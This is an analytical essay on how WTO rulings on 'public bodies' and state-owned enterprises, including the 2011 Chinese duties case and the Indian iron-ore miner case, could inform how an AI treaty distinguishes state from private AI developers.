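# State or private? What WTO public-body rulings and state-owned enterprise chapters teach an AI treaty

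## Why a treaty would sort state from private AI developers, and how trade law does it

A treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would bind governments, but companies train many of the systems it would cover, and some of those companies have a government as a shareholder, a customer or both. Nobody has settled whether such AI developers (organisations that train AI models) legally count as part of the state. Trade lawyers have argued over much the same question for about two decades. The rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) restrain subsidies from governments and mostly leave dealings between private firms alone, so a good deal of money depends on whether a particular steel mill or bank counts as part of the state.

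### What a treaty would use the label for

The most obvious reason for a treaty to sort state from private developers is to exempt some of them. A treaty might cap the computing power used to train any model, then let a military laboratory or a joint project of several governments exceed the cap. The policy paper behind one proposed treaty suggested this for a "Multinational AGI Consortium", though the treaty text left it out. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can. *A few comments on the proposed treaty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the exemption a very bad idea. It argues that the cap exists because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that the system may escape control whether OpenAI, the US military or an international body builds it. That objection seems right for accidents but has less force for misuse, where the risk depends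 heavily on who holds the system.

A treaty might also do the reverse and bind only state developers, perhaps because governments find it easier to make promises about their own laboratories. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives some reason to think this rule would cover the projects that matter, because it predicts that major AI projects will involve states. It also treats well-resourced states as the main threat to any agreement, so it proposes verification strong enough to make a forbidden training run take, for example, more than 100 times as long. But a rule for state developers alone gives every government a motive to make its project look private, say by holding no shares and working through contracts. The treaty's definition of a state developer would then have to withstand attempts at evasion by the same well-resourced states.

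Treaty inspections can extend to private companies. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for example, put Soviet inspectors at a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private contractor (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). A government can order its own laboratory to admit inspectors, but it may need a statute, a warrant or the company's consent to open a private one. A treaty could reasonably allow for that with quick entry to state sites and a slower procedure at private ones. The distinction between state and private sites would also have to be easy to apply. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and an inspectorate working at a similar scale could not argue over the ownership of each site before entering.

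A treaty might also separate state from private developers to settle what a state is responsible for. It could make a state directly answerable for its own developers, so that a forbidden training run by one of them would itself be a breach by the state. For a private developer, the state might owe only a duty to regulate and police. A complaining country would then have to show that the state had failed in that duty, so the same run would be harder to challenge.

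All of these rules are owner-based, meaning that whether they apply depends on who owns or controls the developer. A treaty can do without them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposal with draft treaty text, would postpone AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, possibly for decades, and an exemption for any owner would defeat that aim. *Article IV* of a draft treaty on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies monitoring to the training run and requires the state to hand over checkpoints (saved copies of the model) when the treaty's agency asks for them. The definitions in *Article II* of the same draft cover chips, network links and computing capacity, with 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips as a yardstick. Applying these provisions does not require knowing who owns the developer. The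 state still needs some legal means of getting checkpoints from a company it does not own, so the difference between state and private developers still matters in national law, even where the treaty does not distinguish between them.

### Ownership, control and function

Drafters who still want an owner-based rule have three main criteria to choose from. An invented company, Tarn Models, shows how much their results can differ.

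Tarn has 100 shares. The government holds 60, with one vote each, and the founders hold 40, with ten votes each. Tarn is a state company by ownership but not by control, because the founders have 400 of the 460 votes, choose the board and decide what to train. If a statute also gave Tarn the power to test other companies' models and forbid their sale, it would be performing a governmental function whoever elected the board, even if the government sold all its shares.

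Ownership, control and function each require different evidence. Ownership is usually the easiest to check and probably the easiest to rearrange. A state can exercise control through votes and appointment rights, which are documented, or through a minister's phone calls, which may not be. Judging function requires first deciding what governments do, and countries differ on that. Trade law uses more than one test. Since 2011 the WTO's Appellate Body has looked for governmental authority, while the CPTPP, a trade agreement among Pacific countries and Britain, uses shares, votes and board appointments.

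### How the subsidy rules work

The WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures* (SCM Agreement) defines a subsidy as a financial contribution by a government or public body that confers a benefit. The contribution may be a grant, a loan, an injection of share capital, a tax the government chooses not to collect, the provision of goods or services other than general infrastructure, or the purchase of goods. Income and price support can also qualify as subsidies, but the public-body disputes are about financial contributions.

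*Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a guide from Japan's trade ministry (METI), explains that a benefit exists when the recipient gets better terms than the market offers. For a government loan, the benefit is the difference between what the firm pays and what it would pay on a comparable commercial loan. A government that lends at the market rate makes a financial contribution but confers no benefit.

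Other countries can act against a subsidy only if it is also specific to certain enterprises or industries. A subsidy that goes automatically to every firm meeting neutral written criteria is not specific. A subsidy may still be specific if it is open to all on paper but goes mostly to a few firms.

A country that imports subsidised goods can respond with a countervailing duty, an import duty that offsets the subsidy. A national investigating authority, such as the US Department of Commerce or the European Commission, decides whether to impose one. It normally opens an investigation after a written application by the domestic industry, and the producers who expressly support the application must account for at least 25 per cent of domestic output. The authority has to find a subsidy, material injury to the industry (or the threat of it), and a causal link between the two. If the subsidy is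 less than 1 per cent of the value of the goods, the authority must drop the case.

Much of the evidence is in the files of foreign companies and ministries. The authority sends them questionnaires and allows at least 30 days for a reply. It may visit a foreign firm only if the firm agrees and the firm's government does not object. This access is far more limited than in arms-control inspection, but the SCM Agreement gives parties a reason to cooperate. If a party refuses access or withholds necessary information, the authority may decide on the "facts available", meaning whatever other evidence it has. An exporter that does not disclose its ties to its government can therefore face higher duties.

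The exporting country can challenge the duty at the WTO. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, a panel first hears the case and makes an objective assessment of the facts and the law. Either side could then appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing tribunal of seven members, three of whom sat on each case. The Appellate Body ruled only on points of law and could uphold, modify or reverse the panel's findings. A report takes legal effect when the Dispute Settlement Body, the meeting of all WTO members, adopts it. Adoption is nearly automatic, because only a consensus against the report can stop it and the winning side would have to join that consensus. A losing country that does not comply may eventually face retaliation, usually higher tariffs.

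In a single dispute, the investigating authority, the panel and the Appellate Body could each rule on whether a company belongs to the state. The investigating authority rules first, and it is an agency of the country whose industry asked for protection.

### The three routes in Article 1.1(a)(1)

The opening words of Article 1.1(a)(1) of the SCM Agreement cover financial contributions by "a government or any public body", and the agreement from then on calls both of them "government". It does not define a public body, which has led to most of the litigation.

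If a ministry pays a grant, the authority has little to prove about the actor. It can go straight to benefit and specificity.

If the money or goods come from a separate entity, such as a state-owned bank, the authority can try to show that the entity is a public body, based on its characteristics and its relationship with the government. Once the authority has made that finding, the entity's loans and sales count in the same way as a ministry's, and the authority does not have to show that an official was involved in any particular transaction.

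An entity that is neither government nor public body is a private body. Its conduct counts only if the government "entrusts or directs" it to carry out one of the listed functions, such as lending money or supplying goods. The function must also be one that would normally belong to the government, and the practice must not really differ from what governments normally do. For a private body, the authority has to connect the government to the conduct itself, which usually takes more evidence, and of a different kind.

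The rule's reach depends on how broadly "entrust" and "direct" are read. In a 2005 dispute over US duties on Korean memory chips, the panel read them in a way that could limit them to delegation and command. The WTO's Appellate Body thought that too narrow. It said that a government entrusts a company by giving it responsibility, with or without a formal act of delegation, and may have subtler ways to direct a company than giving an order. METI notes that even administrative guidance, in which officials informally steer companies, may qualify. The Appellate Body admitted that it is hard to say in the abstract which government actions are enough.

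Governments have interests on both sides of these definitions. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide*, a US government publication, notes that the agreement helps companies that compete with subsidised imports and also protects companies targeted by foreign investigations. A wide definition of public body helps a country's industries that compete with imports, but it also exposes its exporters to foreign investigations.

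### A steel mill and a pipe maker

In a hypothetical case, the state owns 70 per cent of the shares in a steel mill. The mill sells 10,000 tonnes of steel a year to a pipe maker at $500 a tonne, when the market price in that country is $600. Only pipe makers get this price, so any subsidy would be specific. The pipe maker turns each tonne of steel into a tonne of pipe, sells the pipe for $800 a tonne and exports part of it. Pipe producers in the importing country lose sales and apply for a duty.

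If the mill is a public body, its steel sales count as a government provision of goods. Under the SCM Agreement, such a sale confers a benefit when the price is "less than adequate remuneration", judged by market conditions in the country where the sale takes place. The shortfall is $100 a tonne, or $1 million a year, which is a subsidy of 12.5 per cent on $8 million of pipe sales. The importing country can charge a duty of up to that rate, or $50,000 on a shipment worth $400,000.

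If the mill is a private body, the authority must look for entrustment or direction by the government. If a ministry told steelmakers in a circular to supply the pipe industry cheaply, that may be enough, and the duty is again 12.5 per cent. If the mill cut its price to clear excess stock, the government made no financial contribution, so the subsidy is zero and the authority must end the investigation.

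The price gap and the injured competitors are the same in every version, but the relevance of the mill's motive changes. The motive hardly matters if the mill is a public body, because the test of benefit depends on the price and not on the reason for it, but the case may depend on motive if the mill is private. If the mill refuses to hand over its board minutes, the authority can use the facts available to decide whether the mill is a public body. An AI treaty with an owner-based rule would have a similarly sharp cutoff, with an exemption or a right of entry at stake instead of the 12.5 per cent.

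### Appeals into the void

This system has had no working court of appeal since December 2019. Appellate Body members serve fixed terms, and the United States has blocked the appointment of successors. METI's *Developments Around the WTO Appellate Body* records that only one member remained in December 2019, when three are needed to hear a case, and that the last term ended a year later. A few appeals already past the hearing stage went ahead, and the final reports came out on 9 June 2020 (Stewart 2020, *WTO Dispute Settlement*). The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that at the meeting of 24 November 2026, Colombia, on behalf of 132 members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the vacancies. The United States refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations that are not in the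 agreements.

The right to appeal survives, however, and under the WTO's procedural rules members may not consider a panel report for adoption until the appeal is complete. A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal to a tribunal with no members, which lawyers call an appeal "into the void". The panel's reasoning remains public and other panels may find it persuasive, but the ruling binds nobody and cannot lead to authorised retaliation. In February 2026 the United States appealed in this way against a panel ruling on tax credits under its Inflation Reduction Act (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). At a meeting the same day, it had blocked appointments to the tribunal for the 95th time.

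Reports that members adopted before the Appellate Body broke down still stand, including the 2011 ruling on public bodies. For new disputes, some members, including China, the European Union, Canada and Japan, have partly replaced it by agreeing to send appeals between themselves to arbitration. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis 2024) shows that others have agreed to arbitration case by case. Turkey, for instance, appealed to arbitrators in a dispute with the EU over pharmaceuticals, and they circulated their award 90 days later. The United States has not joined the arrangement, so if a panel now ruled on whether a Chinese supplier to an exporter in a US duty case was a public body, the losing government could stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing.

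## The 2011 ruling on Chinese state firms and banks: control is not enough

For several years WTO panels treated a company as a public body if a government controlled it. In March 2011 the Appellate Body decided that control was not enough and that a public body must have governmental authority. Since then, a steel mill's sales have not automatically counted as the government's, even if the state owns the mill outright. Trade lawyers still disagree about whether the Appellate Body was right.

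### Korea's export bank

A dispute over Korean shipbuilding shows how the older test worked. The European Communities, as the EU was then called at the WTO, complained that Korea was subsidising its shipyards, partly through loans and guarantees from the Export-Import Bank of Korea (KEXIM). According to the WTO panel report, *Korea – Measures Affecting Trade in Commercial Vessels* (2005), the government held 51.6 per cent of the bank at the end of 2002, the central bank 42.8 per cent and the state-owned Korea Development Bank the rest.

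Korea argued that KEXIM was nevertheless a private body because it did the same business as a private bank. KEXIM could not regulate anyone, and shipbuilders were free to borrow elsewhere. Korea also relied on the articles on state responsibility drafted by the International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts. Under Article 5, the conduct of an entity that is not a state organ counts as the state's if the law gives the entity some governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity at the time. Korea said that a bank making commercial loans was not acting in that capacity.

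The panel thought that Korea was confusing the public-body question with the question of benefit, which the SCM Agreement tests separately. On Korea's approach, the same bank could be private when it lent at the market rate and public when it gave away cash. Korea replied that it meant the bank's general practice. The panel then asked whether all of the lending would have to be commercial or only 80 per cent, and how anyone could tell without first analysing benefit. It compared KEXIM to a police officer who patrols a football match and is still on official duty even if the home club pays a market rate for the service.

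Under the panel's own test, an entity is a public body if the government or another public body controls it, and the government is then responsible for anything the entity does. The panel's main evidence of control was that the government and other public bodies owned all of KEXIM. It also had evidence that Korea's president appointed and dismissed the head of the bank, that the finance minister appointed the other directors, and that a ministry approved an annual programme dividing the bank's lending among activities and industries. Under the 1999 programme, the bank was to support exports of capital goods such as ships. The panel gave less weight to the bank's public purpose, since a private philanthropist may have one too.

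KEXIM was therefore a fairly easy case, and it would probably have counted as a public body under a stricter test too. The control test mattered more for companies whose only known tie to the state was the state's shares in them.

### Pipe, sacks and tyres

In July and August 2007 the US Department of Commerce opened investigations into round steel pipe, rectangular steel pipe, woven sacks and off-road tyres from China. It later imposed countervailing duties ranging from 2.17 per cent for one exporter of rectangular pipe to 616.83 per cent for one exporter of round pipe. China challenged the duties at the WTO in the dispute known as DS379. The Appellate Body's report, *United States – Definitive Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties on Certain Products from China* (2011), describes how Commerce had decided which Chinese companies were public bodies.

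Some of the alleged subsidies were cheap steel, rubber and petrochemicals from state-owned enterprises (SOEs). Commerce treated these suppliers as public bodies mainly because the government held most of their shares. China had asked Commerce to apply a five-factor test it had used in some earlier cases: government ownership, government presence on the board, government control over activities, pursuit of government policies, and creation by statute. In three of the investigations, Commerce said it did not have enough evidence to apply the test. In the tyre case, it said the test was unnecessary for a rubber supplier because nothing in the file cast doubt on the assumption that ownership meant control.

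Commerce had little evidence on the other factors, partly because it had requested information about ownership but not about those factors, as the United States explained at the appeal hearing. Commerce had also declined, in all four investigations, to examine whether the government entrusted or directed the suppliers, so it had no other argument if they were not public bodies.

The United States won at the panel stage. In October 2010 the panel defined a public body as "any entity controlled by a government", according to *WTO Appellate Body Issues Ruling on US Definitive Anti-Dumping and Countervailing Duties* (Layton, Vander Schueren and Berer, 2011). The panel understood control in the everyday sense of a controlling interest in a company, and considered that ownership could be decisive.

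Under that approach, the hypothetical steel mill is a public body. Commerce's majority-ownership rule would also cover the invented AI company Tarn Models, even though its founders hold most of the votes.

### How the Appellate Body reached governmental authority

On appeal, China accepted that a public body may be under government control, and the United States accepted that a body with governmental authority may be a public body if the government also controls it. They disagreed about whether companies that the government controls, but that have no governmental authority, are public bodies. The Appellate Body sided largely with China. It held that a public body must be "an entity that possesses, exercises or is vested with ...".

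The Appellate Body had to derive the meaning of "public body" from the surrounding text because dictionary definitions fit both sides' readings. "Public" can describe something that belongs to the community or something that acts with the community's authority.

The Appellate Body then turned to the label "government", which the agreement applies to both governments and public bodies. The panel had dismissed the shared label as a way to shorten the drafting. The Appellate Body replied that treaty language should have some effect, and that a common label implies common features. This seems right, but it does not settle which features those are. The common feature could be state ownership, which a state-owned steel mill shares with a ministry.

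To choose between the possible features, the Appellate Body returned to *Canada – Dairy*, its 1999 ruling on Canadian milk. It had said there that a government has the effective power to regulate, control or supervise people, or otherwise restrain their conduct, through lawful authority. It concluded that a public body must likewise perform governmental functions or have the authority to perform them. The United States objected that the milk case concerned the agriculture agreement, which refers to governments and "their agencies". The objection has limited force because the Appellate Body mainly needed the earlier case for the meaning of "government", which appears in both agreements.

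The Appellate Body also drew on the contrast with "private body". Because the label "government" also covers public bodies, the "government" that entrusts or directs a private body may itself be a public body. A public body must therefore be able to entrust and direct. The Appellate Body reasoned that nobody can hand over a responsibility they do not have, or give orders without authority, so a public body must have both responsibility and authority of its own.

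This is probably the weakest step. A state holding company can give orders to its subsidiary by voting its shares, as any private parent company can, without any governmental authority. The sentence may also mean only that some public bodies can direct private ones, not that every public body must be able to. A related argument has the same weakness. The Appellate Body pointed out that one item on the agreement's list of financial contributions, giving up tax revenue, is inherently governmental. But the list also includes loans and sales of goods, which ordinary companies make every day.

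The Appellate Body inferred from the requirement that a private body's function "normally" belong to the government that a country's own legal order may help show which functions are governmental there. Practice among WTO members generally may matter too. Turkey, a third party in the case, had complained that China's definition was ambiguous because governmental functions vary between political cultures. The Appellate Body accepted this variation and made it part of the analysis. As a result, two companies doing the same work in different countries could be classified differently.

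### The state-responsibility articles

Korea's argument from Article 5 of the ILC articles had failed in 2005, but China made a version of it in DS379 with more success. Under the Vienna Convention's rules for reading treaties, an interpreter takes account of other relevant rules of international law that apply between the parties. The official commentary on Article 5 says that the state's share in an entity's capital does not decide whether the entity's conduct is attributed to the state. The law empowers every entity covered by Article 5 to exercise governmental authority, if only to a limited extent. This criterion matched the Appellate Body's reading of "public body".

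The United States answered that Article 5 may not be binding custom in all its detail, and the panel had added that the SCM Agreement's own rule would displace Article 5 anyway. The Appellate Body avoided the first point by saying that its result did not depend on Article 5. On the second, it said it was applying the SCM Agreement and using the ILC articles only to interpret that agreement.

It also acknowledged that the two sets of rules work differently. The ILC articles attribute particular conduct to a state, whereas the SCM Agreement can cover all of an entity's loans and sales once it is found to be a public body. Article 5 is therefore an imperfect source for a test that applies to whole companies. If a railway company has its own police force, for example, Article 5 makes the state responsible for the arrests but not for the ticket prices. A finding that the railway is a public body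 could bring the ticket prices under the SCM Agreement too.

### The fear of circumvention

The panel had worried that governments would run companies to hand out subsidies, then use the companies' private status to avoid responsibility. The United States raised the same concern about governments directing companies "behind closed doors". One of the Appellate Body's two answers was that someone interpreting a treaty in good faith cannot start by assuming that a party means to evade its obligations. This is not very persuasive, since drafters often write rules to prevent evasion, and the Appellate Body itself read the provision on private bodies as such a rule.

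The better answer was that provision, which already covers companies that are not public bodies. The Appellate Body also saw a risk that, if any connection to the government made a company a public body, investigating authorities could skip proving entrustment or direction. It thought the agreement's purpose favoured neither a broad nor a narrow definition, because the agreement restrains both subsidies and the duties against them.

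The narrow definition of a public body is therefore only part of the rule. If an AI treaty copied the definition without the provision on private bodies, a government could avoid the obligations on state developers by giving its laboratory no formal powers and instructing it informally, and nothing else in the treaty would cover the laboratory.

### What counts as evidence of authority

The Appellate Body described several ways to show that an entity has governmental authority. The simplest is to point to a statute that grants it. Without one, an investigating authority can show that the entity in fact performs governmental functions, preferably as a sustained and systematic practice.

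An investigating authority can also rely on "meaningful control", which later cases about India's iron ore miner and Turkey's steelmakers developed further. The Appellate Body said that proof of a government's meaningful control over a company and its conduct may, in some circumstances, serve as evidence that the company has governmental authority. But a majority shareholding does not by itself prove meaningful control. The investigating authority needs many formal signs of control and evidence that the government has used that control in a meaningful way. Even then, it may only infer that the company has governmental authority.

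So state ownership does not by itself show that a company is a public body. The state may own a company without running it, and may run it without giving it any governmental task. For example, a state could order its steel mill to maximise profits and dismiss managers who failed to do so. The state would then have a good deal of control over the mill, but the mill would still only be doing what a private mill does.

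An investigating authority must consider all of an entity's relevant characteristics without focusing unduly on one. It also has the burden of proof. The Appellate Body refused to presume that an entity outside the government proper was public or private, and required positive evidence that it was a public body or that the government had entrusted or directed it.

### Why the suppliers and the banks came out differently

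The Appellate Body rejected Commerce's findings on the suppliers in all four investigations because Commerce had relied "principally" on ownership and had not sought the other information it needed. The Appellate Body therefore found that the United States had breached the SCM Agreement. It did not find that the steel and rubber companies were private, and a better investigation of the same companies could have shown that they were public bodies.

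The banks were at issue only in the tyre case, and Commerce had more evidence on them than on the state firms. Most of it came from an earlier investigation of Chinese coated paper, which Commerce simply referred to. The Appellate Body said such a cross-reference would not normally be enough. It accepted this one because both investigations concerned the same kind of banks and covered periods only a year apart (2005 and 2006), and because China had not objected to the cross-reference.

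The paper file began with the state's near-complete ownership of the banking sector, which could not be enough alone under the Appellate Body's reasoning. The most important addition was Article 34 of China's Commercial Banking Law, which requires banks to lend according to the needs of the economy and "under the guidance of State industrial policies". According to a Bank of China share-offering document, the law requires commercial banks to consider the government's macroeconomic policies when they lend, and the banks are encouraged to restrict loans to certain industries. A 2005 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) said that the government appointed the chief executives of the state banks' head offices and that the party kept significant influence over the choice.

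Other points were weaker. Commerce cited evidence that the banks lacked skills in analysis and risk management, which could reflect lending on government orders or simply poor banking. It also noted that it had not received the evidence it needed to document how the banks assessed loans to the paper industry.

In the tyre investigation, Commerce added a statement by a Tianjin official that the city's commission for state assets supervised the state banks. It also cited an International Monetary Fund working paper that found little clear evidence that the banks had begun to behave commercially.

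The Appellate Body concluded that this evidence, taken together, supported Commerce's finding that the banks exercised governmental functions for the Chinese government. It said it might not have reached the same conclusion itself, but its task was to decide whether a reasonable and objective authority could have done so on Commerce's evidence. The same test applied to suppliers and banks, and the results differed because Commerce had collected different evidence about each.

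The ruling relies heavily on Article 34, perhaps too heavily. The offering document described the law as a duty on commercial banks in general, so the provision may do little to distinguish a state bank from a private one. Many private firms also have to follow government policy, and few people would call an electricity company part of the government because it must buy wind power. The argument is stronger when the law is combined with the appointments and the ownership, because together they show that the government had both a policy for the banks and a means of making them follow it.

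The facts were also open to dispute. Liao (2013), in *Whether China's State-Owned Commercial Banks Constitute "Public Bodies"*, a University of Toronto thesis, argues that the banks' policy role had largely faded even though the state remained the majority owner. Liao also prefers a test of governmental function to one of control. If Liao is right about the banks, the functional test, though better, produced a doubtful result the first time it was applied.

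China also gained less than it seems from winning on the suppliers. Elsewhere in the ruling, the Appellate Body let Commerce reject Chinese steel prices as a benchmark for measuring the subsidy's benefit. It considered those prices distorted because state firms had about 96 per cent of the market. An exporter whose supplier was found to be a public body could therefore face a duty calculated from higher foreign prices. *The Appellate Body Report in DS379 (US-AD/CVD)* (2011), a post on a trade-law blog, criticises the ruling for finding that state ownership was not enough to make a steel mill a public body, but was enough to treat the mill as government when judging whether prices were genuine.

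### Is the test right?

The WTO's members adopted the report on 25 March 2011, and it drew criticism even from people with no particular sympathy for the US duties. Cartland, Depayre and Woznowski (2012), in *Is Something Going Wrong in the WTO Dispute Settlement?*, argue that the question is simply whether a government can use an entity as a conduit for subsidies. A company can be a conduit without having governmental authority. If the state can make its steel mill sell cheaply to pipe makers, the pipe makers get the same help as if a ministry had sold them the steel at that price.

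Another objection, which the United States raised in the case, is that the words "or any public body" seem to add nothing if a public body must have the attributes of government. China replied that its definition went beyond formal organs of the state and could include companies that the government owns or controls, provided they had the necessary authority. A state development bank with a statutory mandate would be an example. On this reading the words are not redundant, but they cover much less than an ordinary reader might expect.

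*WTO Rules on State-Owned Enterprises Revisited* (Arora 2025) defends the Appellate Body and reports several critics' views. The trade-law scholars Joost Pauwelyn and Robert Howse object to using the ILC articles because the SCM Agreement has its own special rules on subsidies. Pauwelyn adds that the ILC rules on attribution determine who is responsible for a wrongful act, whereas Article 1 of the SCM Agreement defines a subsidy. The Appellate Body said its result did not depend on Article 5 of the ILC articles, which limits the force of these objections. But without Article 5, its reading rests on the shared label and the contrast with private bodies, and neither requires that reading.

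Most of the practical disagreement is about what each stage of the subsidy test is for. Pauwelyn argues, much as the 2005 panel did, that the first stage should establish only who provided the loan or the goods. He says the benefit stage then tests whether the terms were commercial, so being called a public body does not harm a state company that behaves like any other firm. Arora replies that under a control test, a state mill that cuts its price for purely commercial reasons can trigger a duty, while a private mill that does the same cannot.

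Arora's reply is right about the unequal treatment, but critics can fairly object that the two mills are not always in the same position. A private mill that sells too cheaply for too long will run out of money. A state mill may have an owner who covers its losses, as the European Communities said of KEXIM, whose net losses the Korean government had to cover. The case for treating the mills differently is strongest where the state covers losses, and ownership is only a rough guide to whether it does.

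Defenders also have evidence from research by Ru Ding, cited by Arora, on how Chinese state companies make decisions. Ding found that the government and its agency for state assets make the major decisions in wholly state-owned or state-controlled companies that the government considers important. In other companies with state shareholders, major decisions are made at shareholder meetings, where the agency has influence. In competitive industries, insiders control the board and routine decisions mostly follow the market, but in monopoly industries the government helps set prices. A presumption that the state set the price would therefore often be wrong for a steel mill selling to pipe makers, but safer for a company that has a monopoly or that the government considers important.

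Critics reply that government direction is hard to prove. A government that controls the board may need only a phone call to pass on its wishes, and a competitor abroad will have no record of it. The facts-available rule helps an investigating authority when a government withholds documents, but much less when nobody wrote anything down. A control test avoids this problem because shares and appointments are on record. Defenders of the ruling answer that a test so easy for the authority to apply is also easy to abuse for protectionist ends.

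As a compromise, Pauwelyn proposes presuming that a firm has governmental authority if the government meaningfully controls it, which would take more than a majority shareholding to show. The exporting government could then rebut the presumption. He reasons that this government usually has the relevant evidence anyway. Arora objects that this would make countries justify legitimate ways of running their companies. She would keep the authority test and publish an illustrative list of signs, such as government vetoes over strategy or a legal duty to charge affordable prices, with no single sign decisive. Her list would make the results more predictable, but whoever applies the test would still have to weigh the signs against each other. Pauwelyn's presumption seems more workable where the government does hold the evidence. It is harder to justify where a government has nothing to disclose and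 must prove that it did not interfere.

It is also unclear how many companies the choice of test affects. *What Is a 'Public Body' for the Purpose of Determining a Subsidy*, an article published soon after the ruling, found that the new standard added uncertainty but had not clearly narrowed the conduct that the subsidy rules cover. Arora reports a disagreement over China. Mark Wu, a trade-law scholar, considered the authority test a significant obstacle to applying the rules to Chinese state firms. Zhou and colleagues thought the test left plenty of room to apply them, because Chinese law requires some of these firms to carry out government policy and the Communist Party takes part in their management.

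Governments have been more concerned about the ruling. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) has quoted a later dissent within the Appellate Body that called the 2011 definition the "original mistake". In January 2020 the EU, the United States and Japan proposed examining whether to add state-owned enterprises to the definition of a public body. *Regulating SOEs Through the SCM Agreement* (2023) contrasts this proposal with using the existing rulings to cover them.

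## India's iron ore miner and Turkey's steelmakers: how much evidence of control is enough

The 2011 ruling let investigating authorities use a government's "meaningful control" of a company as evidence of governmental authority, but left open how much evidence they would need. Two later disputes over US duties help answer this. They concerned an Indian mining company about 98 per cent owned by the government, and a Turkish steelmaker just under half owned by a military pension fund. The US Department of Commerce treated both companies as public bodies, and WTO rulings faulted it both times. Commerce then made a fuller case that the Indian miner was a public body, and India failed to overturn that finding.

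### The first case against the miner

The National Mineral Development Corporation (NMDC) sells iron ore to Indian steelmakers. The US Department of Commerce decided that NMDC charged too little for the ore and counted the shortfall as a subsidy when it set countervailing duties on Indian hot-rolled steel. India challenged the duties at the WTO in 2012, in the dispute numbered DS436.

Commerce had written little about why it considered NMDC a public body. According to the WTO Appellate Body's report of December 2014, Commerce's 2004 review of the duties described NMDC as a mining company "governed by" India's Ministry of Steel and noted the government's 98 per cent shareholding. In its 2007 review, Commerce said majority ownership was enough unless something in the file suggested otherwise, much as it had reasoned in the Chinese tyre case.

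The government also appointed two of NMDC's 13 directors and approved another seven. Indian officials had told Commerce that the two appointees came from the Ministry of Steel. According to NMDC's website, the company was under the ministry's "administrative control", though Commerce had not mentioned this in its decisions.

The panel that first heard the case thought this evidence was enough. It accepted that shares alone could not establish meaningful control, but it considered the government's role in choosing directors "extremely relevant" and also gave weight to the words on the website. In December 2014 the Appellate Body reversed the panel's finding and held that Commerce had not adequately explained why NMDC was a public body.

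### Having control and using it

The Appellate Body said that the panel had mistakenly treated meaningful control as the definition of a public body, when it is only evidence that may help Commerce prove that an entity is one.

The panel had also accepted too little evidence of meaningful control. The shares, the power to choose directors and the words on the website showed that the government could control NMDC. The Appellate Body considered these "formal indicia of control" relevant, but Commerce also needed to examine whether the government had in fact exercised control over NMDC and its conduct. Evidence that a minister had set the price of ore or overruled the board on a sale would presumably have helped to show this.

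India wanted the Appellate Body to go further and treat the appointment of directors as a consequence of owning shares, so that the two would count as one piece of evidence. The Appellate Body refused, saying that the power to appoint directors and the independence of those directors were distinct factors. This is sensible, because a state with 98 per cent of the shares could leave the choice of directors to an independent committee or fill the board with civil servants.

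The same point blurs the line between formal signs of control and actual control. A director who works for the Ministry of Steel can know what the ministry wants without a written instruction. Seven more directors needed the government's approval and may have hoped to be reappointed. Even without a recorded instruction, evidence about who the directors were, how long they served and whether the government had ever removed one could have shown a good deal about the government's use of control.

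Some of the evidence weighed against a finding of government control. India had told Commerce that NMDC was a "Miniratna", a status that gives a state company more freedom over investment and staffing. India said NMDC handled all commercial matters itself and needed the government only for certain personnel matters and for investments above specified limits. Commerce did not discuss this in its decisions, and the Appellate Body found it "troubling" that the panel had not properly considered the omission.

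The Miniratna evidence was not very strong. It came from a government that wanted lower duties, and a government that grants autonomy can usually withdraw it. The Appellate Body still found that Commerce could not rely on the government's shareholding and its role in appointing the board while ignoring evidence of the company's freedom to trade, though it did not find that NMDC was independent.

US lawyers also could not repair the decision afterwards. The panel had given weight to the website, but the Appellate Body said the question was whether Commerce's own written reasons were adequate. This was a little harsh on Commerce, which lost partly because it had not collected and discussed evidence that nobody had yet told it to look for. It had made the main decisions before 2011, and the United States explained that Commerce had applied "a simple control test" because WTO rulings up to then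 had supported one.

A WTO panel still drew this distinction in its October 2025 ruling on EU duties on Indonesian stainless steel. It examined ownership and "formal indicia" of control separately from Indonesia's domestic regulations.

### Two definitions the Appellate Body rejected

Both governments also asked for a clearer definition of a public body. India wanted a narrow definition that required a public body to have the power to regulate, control or supervise others. NMDC mines and sells iron ore, so it would almost certainly have been a private body under this definition.

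The 2011 ruling gave some support to India's argument that a public body must have the power to regulate others, because it had borrowed its account of government from the *Canada – Dairy* case. In India's case, the Appellate Body said that the dairy case did not determine the meaning of "public body", because it concerned different words in a different agreement. Some public bodies may regulate people or companies, but an entity can perform a governmental function without doing so. A state agency that pays out housing grants, for example, may have no power to regulate anyone.

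India also argued that a public body must have the power to entrust or direct private companies, and the Appellate Body's 2011 reasoning had seemed to support this. The United States objected that many ministries and agencies are part of the government but have no legal power to entrust or direct a private company. The Appellate Body said it had never made this power a requirement. That removed a weak step from the 2011 argument but left its conclusion with less support.

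The United States proposed a wider definition that would have covered any entity a government controls fully enough to use the entity's resources as its own, even if the entity has no governmental authority. The Appellate Body found this hard to reconcile with the 2011 test and accepted only that such control "may certainly be relevant evidence".

The Appellate Body gave investigating authorities a list of things to consider instead of either definition. The list covers the entity's functions, its relationship with the government, the legal and economic environment, and government policy for the sector. It does not specify which functions are governmental. When Commerce reopened the NMDC case, much of the argument was about whether mining is a governmental function.

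### The same miner with a fuller record

Commerce again found that NMDC was a public body, this time relying on the company's purpose. USTR's *Responses of the United States to the Panel's Questions* (2019) sets out the argument. India's government owned the country's mineral resources, so arranging for their exploitation was a government function. The government had set up NMDC to perform part of that function, developing all minerals except coal, petroleum and atomic minerals. NMDC was therefore exploiting public property on the government's behalf.

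The record included two reports on Indian mining policy, the Dang and Hoda reports. The Dang report quoted a 1957 statute that declared it "expedient in the public interest" for the national government to control the regulation of mines and the development of minerals.

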